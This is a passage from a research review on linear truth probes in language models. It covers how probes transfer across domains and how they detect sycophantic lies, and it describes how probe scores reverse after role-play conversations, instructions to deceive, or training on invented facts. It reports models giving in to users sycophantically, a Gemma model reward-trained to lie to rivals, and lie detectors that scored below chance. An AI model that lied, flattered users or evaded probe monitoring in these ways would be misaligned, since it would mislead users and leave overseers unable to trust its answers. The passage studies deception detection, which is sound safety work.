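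The direction computed from biology questions gave no improvement in the same model, probably because it came from only 10 to 30 examples. A direction estimated from so little data will have a low cosine with almost any other, including a better estimate of the same direction. Noise is a less likely explanation for the contrast with TruthfulQA, where the science direction improved accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 42 for a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself. Armstrong and colleagues think the TruthfulQA direction separates cautious answers from overconfident ones, in which case it may not be a truth direction in the same sense.

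### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues' truthfulness spectrum hypothesis holds that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several and some in only one. Poor transfer between domains would then show only that a probe had learned a blend of these directions, so they reject it as evidence that the model represents truth separately in each domain.

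They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They also used three earlier tests in which a model has a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading, and built two new sets of lies.

To build the sycophancy set, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics exam questions. They then asked each question again, after a short biography of an expert who favoured one of the options. If the model first chose A but switches to D when the expert favours D, the answer counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert favours A and the model repeats A. The model agrees with the expert both times, so a probe can't tell the two cases apart just by detecting agreement.

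In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers count the true statements as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the two new sets of lies. A single probe trained on all the domains together performed nearly as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain often fails to find it.

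The transfer among the five truth types is good evidence of a shared readout, because the probes had no labelled examples from the type they were tested on. One language model wrote both the true and the false statements for four of the types, so a consistent difference in style between them could explain some of the transfer. This is less likely for the ethical statements, which came from an existing dataset and had a different format.

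The probes' failure on expectation-inverted statements, where their AUROC was 0.55, is puzzling because tracking either literal truth or the user's expectations would have produced a score far from 0.5. The labels for these statements are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would have an AUROC near 0. A probe that tracked whether the speaker was meeting the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1.

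Because the labels are reversed after the request to pretend, the jointly trained probe must score "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as a lie after that request to succeed in every context. Its direction therefore can't represent factual truth. It resembles the polarity-sensitive direction in the account of negation, except that the prompt, rather than the word "not", reverses its meaning.

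### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Calling the switched answers lies assumes that the model still believes its first answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its mind. If it did, an accurate truth probe would score the new answer as true, and this test would count that as a failure. The model switched on 8.5% of questions, more often when it was unsure or had been wrong at first. Sincere updating would produce that pattern, but so would giving in more easily when unsure. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently. This makes sincere updating less likely but doesn't rule it out.

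The separation between sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood seems to grow in post-training. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but this fell to 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

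Two possible effects of post-training could explain the drop in AUROC. Post-training may have changed how the model represents a lie told to please someone (a change in the readout), or it may have made the model more likely to accept what users tell it (a change in its verdicts). Even in the base models, an AUROC of 0.74 is well short of reliable detection.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophancy and ordinary falsehood have more in common than these results suggest. He computed one direction from prompts in which the user states a wrong or a right answer, and another from plain false and true statements. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.44 to 0.73 across six models. In three models, probes trained on the sycophancy prompts classified plain statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, but in a fourth the AUROC was only 0.61.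 The same small set of attention heads contributed heavily to both directions. When Pandey silenced these heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after).

Pandey attributes the weaker transfer in Ying and colleagues' study to probes that learned too much task-specific detail, but the two studies also used different cases. Pandey derived his direction from activations taken before the model answers, using all the prompts in which the user is mistaken, including those where the model goes on to correct the mistake. Ying and colleagues looked only at answers where the model gave in. A model could represent the user's claim as false in most conversations and still represent it as true in the minority where it gives in.

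### Similarity weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues think that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure for comparing probes. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200. A probe's weights along the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, yet they count fully towards the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

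similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / (√(w_A·Σw_A) × √(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much each component varies and how the components vary together.

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they appear nearly opposite. If the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, weighting each term by its variance gives a similarity of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes agree on typical data. For example, they score an activation of (10, 1) as 13 and 7, and one of (−10, 1) as −7 and −13.

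Across all pairs of domains, Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the real probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, although the ordinary cosine between the two domains' probes was close to zero.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a domain's own probe is almost always right, any other probe whose scores closely track it must also do well in that domain. The measure therefore shows that a small cosine is poor evidence of separate representations, which weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from the angles between probes. It doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't, and it doesn't cast doubt on the transfer failures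 that Azizian and colleagues observed.

The similarity also depends on the dataset. If the variances in the example were swapped, giving the first number a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100, the same two probes would have a similarity of almost −1. Two probes can therefore be interchangeable on statements that people have checked but disagree on other kinds of statements.

### Removing directions from the activations

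To look for directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues used concept erasure. One method, iterative nullspace projection, begins by training a probe with weights w. It then subtracts from every activation the part that lies along w:

a′ = a − ((w·a)/(w·w)) w

If w = (1, 1, 0) and a = (3, 1, 2), then w·a = 4 and w·w = 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1, 0) and leaves (1, −1, 2). After the method does the same to every activation, they all score zero along w. A new probe trained on what is left has to use a direction at right angles to w, which the method can then remove in the same way.

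Ying and colleagues applied this in stages, first training probes on all the domains together and removing five directions in turn. They then did the same for smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove directions that only some domains share. Finally, they trained probes on each domain separately. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on the logical statements to 100% on the insider-trading examples. Most of the directions found in the last stage were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

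They also used LEACE to look for partial sharing. This method makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. The researchers erased the truth signal for one kind of statement at a time and retrained probes for the others. Each new probe still worked almost perfectly in its own domain. This rules out the possibility that every domain relies on the same single direction, because erasing it for one domain would have removed the signal from all of them.

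The retrained probes still transferred to some domains but no longer to others, depending on what had been erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which two domains can share directions that a third lacks. The best fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to directions shared by all domains or found in only one.

High accuracy in only one domain could also come from a quirk of the dataset. For example, one of the false logical statements is that if a = b and b = c, then "a never equals c". If words like "never" appear more often in the false statements, a probe can use them without detecting truth. The experiments also test only whether there is a shared readout, not whether the model's verdicts are consistent.

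### One signal or a sum of several

A probe trained jointly on two domains can succeed even if they share no signal. For example, true and false statements about geography might have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false sums have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on geography learns (1, 0) and gives every sum a score of zero, so it does no better than chance on sums. A probe trained on both can learn (1, 1), which scores every true statement at 1 and every false one at −1.

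In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can usually combine a few unrelated directions in this way. The five general directions that Ying and colleagues extracted are somewhat harder to explain as combinations, but they could be if each domain has several directions of its own. Combination does not explain transfer among the five truth types, because a combined probe has to be trained on examples from every domain it combines, and those probes were each trained on only one.

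A better test of joint training is to leave one domain out. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their tasks and tested them on the seventh, where they did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. Approximating the seventh task's probe with a weighted sum of the other six also worked poorly. A more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better than the linear probe. Six tasks may be too few, though, since probes that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on 41 datasets did transfer to new kinds of task.

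Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. They take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But directions interfere only if they conflict. Adding seven copies of the same direction gives a longer version of it, which ranks statements in the same order. The result is therefore equally consistent with one shared direction and with seven unrelated ones.

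Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05, making the ratio about 5% larger. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, making the ratio about 7% smaller. The logarithm changed most, by around 0.10 up or down, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

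The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but more so for the wrong one. Ying and colleagues suggest that probes may form general directions by combining domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific directions affect the model's output.

The experiment can't establish this, because it tested only factual questions. A direction that is also meant to detect sycophancy contains components irrelevant to facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The method used to find the directions may also matter, as it did in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests, so the model could still use a general signal close to the direction that Ying and colleagues tested.

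### Knowledge, mixed subjects and the number of dimensions

The number of directions a truth signal occupies may depend on what the model knows. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using pairs of true and false sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He subtracted each false sentence's activation from its true partner's, then found the single direction that accounts for most of these differences. The table compares this dominant direction with an ordinary linear probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

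| Statements | AUROC of the dominant direction | AUROC of the linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model completed CounterFact statements correctly only 32% of the time. Vicidomini concludes that the truth signal is concentrated along one direction for facts the model knows, and spreads over more directions when the model doesn't know the facts or the subjects are mixed.

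The evidence on whether the gap is related to a model's knowledge is weak. The gap is only 0.011 larger for obscure facts than for common ones, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.022 that he estimates for a single AUROC with 250 pairs. Comparisons between models are inconsistent. In the Llama-3.2 models, the gap shrank from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share of facts the model could complete rose from 36% to 42%. In the two Granite models, the gap grew slightly, from 0.144 to 0.150, as that share rose from 26% to 34%.

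Mixing subjects had a much larger effect. The gap of 0.203 means that the best direction for telling true from false in mixed material differs from the one along which the true–false differences are largest. It doesn't mean that several readouts are necessary, because the linear probe also reads a single direction. A probe that added up components from several subjects would produce this gap.

Directions can also look unrelated because the model doesn't know the facts well enough, which makes the estimated directions noisy. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, and checked whether the pattern of cosines among them recurred in fresh samples. In OLMo-2-1B, the correlation between samples was 0.59 for all 33 kinds and about 0.9 for the 13 on which the model could separate true from false reasonably well.

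A direction fitted to pooled data may not be general. In an earlier analysis of eight kinds of fact, the dominant direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for facts about continents. The continent direction pointed the opposite way from the directions for facts about languages, so the pooled direction had mostly captured one subject.

That analysis used sentences without a final full stop, so the last token was part of the answer, such as "star" or "planet". Its activation reflected which word it was as well as whether the sentence was true. Adding the full stop rotated the overall truth direction by more than 60 degrees. Across six models, the average gap between the dominant direction and the linear probe was 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it. Truth looked almost one-dimensional without the full stop because the identity of the answer word dominated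 the measurement.

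## Truth probes when the conversation or the instructions change

Tests across domains vary the claim, but other experiments keep the claim fixed and vary the text around it, by adding a long conversation, an instruction to lie or a sentence of evidence. These experiments provide evidence about the model's verdicts as well as the probe's readout, because a model with a single belief state should judge "sound can't travel through a vacuum" the same way before and after a chat about something else. The probe's score reversed in several of these experiments, and researchers disagree about why.

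### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave yes/no questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Others were about the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them examine how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

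They trained a linear probe on generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and summarised its performance with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the non-factual answer, and the sum runs over all questions. If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

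In the first test, a short scripted conversation, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gave two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end, the margin on new factual questions was negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in another model, Qwen3 14B.

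Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect whichever answer was expected in the conversation. That is normally the factual answer, because post-training rewards factual answers. They therefore trained a new probe on the generic questions, both alone and after the opposite-day conversation, so that it couldn't classify both sets correctly just by tracking the expected answer. They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

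### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers tested the new probe on two longer scripts. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models or people wrote both scripts, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part.

The margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, so the probe now gave a higher score to the answer that Gemma experiences qualia. Gemma's accuracy on each set of questions changed in much the same way.

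| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the "factual" answers about consciousness assume that Gemma has no conscious experience. The drop on identity questions after the chakras script suggests that the change spread to related claims, which might be expected since the model calls itself a god in that conversation.

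If the model had reversed its whole representation of truth, the probe's classifications of generic facts would have flipped too. Because only some claims flipped, the result suggests that the model's assessment of those claims changed, or that the probe tracks something else about them. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions after these same conversations, which favours the finding that generic facts hold. But the pattern was similar across the later layers, so the choice probably matters little.

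The method of finding the direction matters more. Contrast-consistent search finds one without truth labels. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified generic questions well when no conversation came first. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

The topic questions flipped again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so replaying someone else's words did not cause the flips. The effect may depend on model size, since it was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The smallest model may make less use of a long conversation.

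### Arguments, stories and roles

In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. The chakras flip was also partly reversible. When the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks the model to review its earlier responses and the model criticises them, the margin on chakras questions moved substantially back towards the factual answers but stayed below zero.

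Stories affected the probe's scores much less than the conversations did. After Gemma wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores on related questions barely moved. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Mentioning strange claims is therefore not enough to flip the probe. But if Gemma also kept answering correctly after the stories, a probe that tracks the answer Gemma is about to give would produce the same result.

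Lampinen and colleagues interpret these findings as role-play, in which the representations change to fit the model's role while its underlying knowledge stays intact. The speed of the swings supports this interpretation, since a model that had lost a fact could hardly recover it one message later. But a model that held different beliefs in each role could also switch quickly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines that possibility with characters induced in several ways.

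In a steering experiment, the researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that predicts whether "Yes" is the factual reply. Without a prior conversation, steering Gemma along this direction made it say "Yes" more often. The same steering made it say "No" more often after the chakras script, but still made it say "Yes" more often after the consciousness script. The direction may have changed meaning in the chakras conversation, or Gemma may still have represented the factual answer at that token and then given the opposite, as on opposite day. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used a different token from the main probe.

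### Instructions to deceive

An explicit instruction to lie is simpler than a long conversation because it specifies how the answer should relate to the truth. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest instruction, a deceptive one, and a neutral one that only asked them to assess the statement. On affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% under the neutral instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. On negated statements, it fell from 94% to 32%, so the model was worse at lying about them. Mistral-7B largely failed to follow the deceptive instruction and still labelled 92% of affirmative statements correctly.

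Long and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict the label the model was about to give. The probes worked well under all three instructions and did best around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that the factual signal remains when the model is told to deceive, and that later layers then select the opposite word.

Their probes can't establish this, because they predict the model's answer and the researchers trained a separate one for each instruction. When a model inverts nearly every answer, the statements it is about to call true are almost the same set as the false statements, so a probe could succeed by detecting either property. A better test would train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. The probe would be tracking truth if it still ranked true statements above false ones, and the model's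 answer if the ranking reversed.

A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under the honest and neutral instructions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Those under the deceptive instruction diverged sharply from the honest ones around layers 10 to 16 of Llama. Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation of the model's truth axis. But each average covers both true and false statements, so most of the difference between them cancels out. The divergence could instead reflect the model's representation of the instruction to lie, which would appear even if its truth direction had not moved.

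### Evidence and other text before a claim

Some changes in context should change a model's judgment of whether a claim is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a claim and measured how the probes' outputs changed. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter support the answer "December" and contradict "June".

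In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe gave claims an average probability of being true of about 0.50 when they stood alone. Supporting premises raised the average to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. Although the probe was trained without premises, its output changed as a single belief state should in response to evidence.

Irrelevant text moved the same probe about as much as real premises did. On average, premises made of random characters shifted its output 1.04 times as much as the real premises, and unrelated premises shifted it 0.90 times as much. Training the probe on claims that followed real premises lowered these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. A change in a probe's score after new text therefore does not necessarily mean that the model used the text as evidence.

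The researchers also labelled premises "incorrect" to test whether the model relies on what the text asserts or on its own assessment of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to the label than the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. If so, a model's own scripted statements about chakras could serve as premises for its next answer.

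They then changed the premises' activations directly. In Llama-2-13B, moving affirmed premises towards "false" lowered the probability of the claims they support by at most around ten percentage points, and raised the probability of the claims they contradict. A statement's position along the truth direction therefore affects the position of a later, related statement. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a change in its next word would be, because the effect depends on the logical relation between the two statements.

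Context may also rotate the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation that precedes the false completion from the one that precedes the true completion. They then measured the angle between the vector computed with the passage and the vector computed without it.

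The vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and moved closer together in the middle layers, though they never coincided. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of irrelevant or meaningless text did. Passages that agreed with the model turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more than those texts did.

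These angles provide little information about truth itself. If Adarsh and colleagues had swapped the labels "true" and "false" on any statement, both of its vectors would have reversed and the angle between them would have stayed the same. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, though that difference may well depend on whether the model thinks the statement is true.

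A probe can also fail because it reads activations at the wrong point in the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned simple true and false statements into conversations. Probes trained on the plain statements transferred well to short chats that end with the statement. But both these probes and probes trained on the short chats transferred poorly to chats where small talk followed the statement. The researchers had centred the activations for each format and topic, so a shifted threshold can't explain the failure.

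Adding a fixed closing phrase that asks the model to consider truths and lies in the conversation restored much of the transfer. Asking it to count letters instead also helped, but less. A plausible explanation for the original failure is that the final token's activation had stopped carrying much information about the earlier false statement, and the phrase brought it back. It is less likely that the model had changed its judgment of that statement, since the phrase comes after it and adds no evidence about it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested only two 8-billion-parameter models, and the phrase slightly reduced performance on some of the short chats.

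### Models trained to give wrong answers

An early study found that the truth can stay readable after a model is trained to contradict it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appears. In an addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

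They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To grade the result, they measured how much of the gap the probe closed between a poor reference probe and a good one:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The AUROC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

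This is close to the situation that eliciting latent knowledge is meant to address. But the set-up is favourable to probing, because the same training that taught Bob's errors also rewarded correct answers for Alice, so the model had to remain able to compute them. In the addition task, the sum also comes before the name that determines whose answer the model should give.

The reverse experiment makes it harder to call the recovered answer the model's belief. Probes trained to predict Bob's errors in Bob's prompts also tended not to match the model's output on Alice's prompts. The activations seem to carry information about both answers, whichever name appears. This is unsurprising for some tasks, because Bob's rule depends on a simple feature of the text, such as whether a sentence contains a word like "never".

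Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues point out that training on Alice's prompts doesn't determine which of the two a probe learns to track, because the correct answer and the model's output are the same in those prompts.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

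*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate this ambiguity. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The table lists the four cases, with scores for two idealised probes.

| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score if the probe tracks truth | Score if it tracks the prescribed answer |
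|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |

A researcher who trains only on allies sees the first two rows, where the two probes are indistinguishable. More allies can't help, because the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical in every one. With rivals, the probe that tracks truth has an AUROC of 1 and the other has an AUROC of 0. More generally, any ally-trained probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 on rival trials, so 0.1 for truth is the same finding as 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

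A real probe may blend the two signals, truth and the prescribed answer. Jayabahu compares this to how a probe trained only on affirmative statements blends two truth-related directions. A blended probe ranks rival trials correctly if truth has the larger weight and backwards if the prescribed answer does. Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies also separate literal truth from what the user asked for.

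In the main experiment, he rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every test trial. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a particular letter. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role could achieve this, because the relation between the answer and the truth reverses with the role. The activations must therefore contain further information about the bit.

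Reversed scores also appeared without any training to deceive. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. For one wording, he compared two probes, one trained on ally trials with that wording and the other on ally trials with a reference wording. Both classified every new ally trial correctly. On rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. Both were tested on the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes.

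The recovered bit is a limited kind of truth, since the prompt states it and the probe may be reading a retained copy. In a variation, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe with mixed training still recovered it perfectly from deeper layers of a version of Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive, but did no better than chance up to layer 16, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. Simple copying is therefore unlikely to explain the result in the variation, though in one of the runs the model lied on only about half of the rival trials.

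The model also may not use the direction that the mixed-trained probe finds. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along that direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that has not been caught lying. Finally, it used about twice as many examples as ally-only training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels.

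The same ambiguity affects published lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]". On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers that followed the instruction above correct answers that broke it.

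They then trained a probe on simple statements plus yes/no questions with instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored perfectly on the formatting test. Its AUROC was 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same prompt to play a character who rejects established facts, such as a flat-earther. On two Gemma models, including the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used, the AUROC stayed at or above 0.900.

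### Explaining a reversed score

When a probe scores below chance, the correct answer can still be perfectly readable along another direction, as in Jayabahu's game, so the score doesn't show that the model has lost the truth. But the failed steering and the retained copy of the bit show that a readable answer isn't necessarily a belief. Either way, a fixed probe fails as a monitor after the reversal because it will label false statements as true.

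The chakras flip is harder to blame on a badly trained probe, because the training data already included cases where the truth and the requested answer differ, and generic facts kept their scores in the same conversation. But opposite day distinguishes between only some of the things the probe might detect. Someone playing opposite day knowingly says the reverse of the real answer, while someone preaching about chakras appears to mean it, so a probe that tracks what the speaker sincerely accepts would stay accurate on opposite day and still flip in the chakras conversation. If the probe detects sincere acceptance, the result is evidence for beliefs that depend on role, but it doesn't show whether the model also keeps a separate record of the facts.

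The flat-earther result suggests that such a record may exist, since a probe trained on different data kept ranking the facts correctly in the same Gemma model. But the flat-earther experiment used a short system prompt and a single question, while the other used a long conversation, and the probes read different tokens. von Klinski and colleagues did not test long conversations.

A direct comparison would be to train a probe on topic questions from many conversations in which the model's answers have flipped, then apply it without retraining to a conversation on a new subject. Success would mean that the model's judgment of what is true can still be read in a common format while the model speaks for someone else. Failure would be less conclusive, because the model might represent that judgment in a form that a linear probe can't read.

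## Role-play, personas and what the model represents as true

A language model role-playing Aristotle writes that the Sun circles the Earth. The text alone doesn't show whether the model is closer to the real Aristotle, who believed this, or to an actor playing him, who doesn't. Researchers have therefore examined what a model does with such a claim afterwards, and how a truth probe scores the claim while the model is in character.

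### Belief depth in implanted facts

The behavioural tests come from research on false facts deliberately implanted in models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news about a golfer to "gravity follows an inverse cube law". They compared three methods. The first was to argue for the claim as convincingly as possible in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The second was to edit the weights that store particular facts. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, was to train the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and papers written as if the claim were true.

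The researchers define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether the model keeps the claim under pressure, such as a warning that its training included a falsehood, or four rounds of argument with another model. Finally, they applied a truth probe trained on general knowledge.

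Persuasive prompts and training on invented documents both changed how the model handled related tasks. For most claims, both also made the probe classify the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the implanted claims, while the model trained on documents defended all but the least plausible ones. Editing the weights worked poorly on nearly every test.

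Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting didn't change what the model really believed. But a prompted model that gives up a claim when challenged may have believed it only weakly. Its only support for the claim is a few paragraphs of instructions, and much of what it learned in training counts against the claim. A sincere believer might also give up a claim when someone discredits its only source.

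In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, including implanted true facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising recent training. The probes still caught most of the falsehoods that came from documents. They missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems, so it may have detected traces of the invented documents rather than disbelief.

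The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that a model has a single belief state. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating the law. The request suggests that the passage contains an error but gives no evidence about gravity.

### Fifteen historical characters

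*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adapts these tests to characters. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Both sets are false today, so a probe that tracks only present-day truth should respond to them similarly whatever role the model plays.

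They induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 biographical questions and answers without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer answers that fit this description to its usual ones, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

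For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned.

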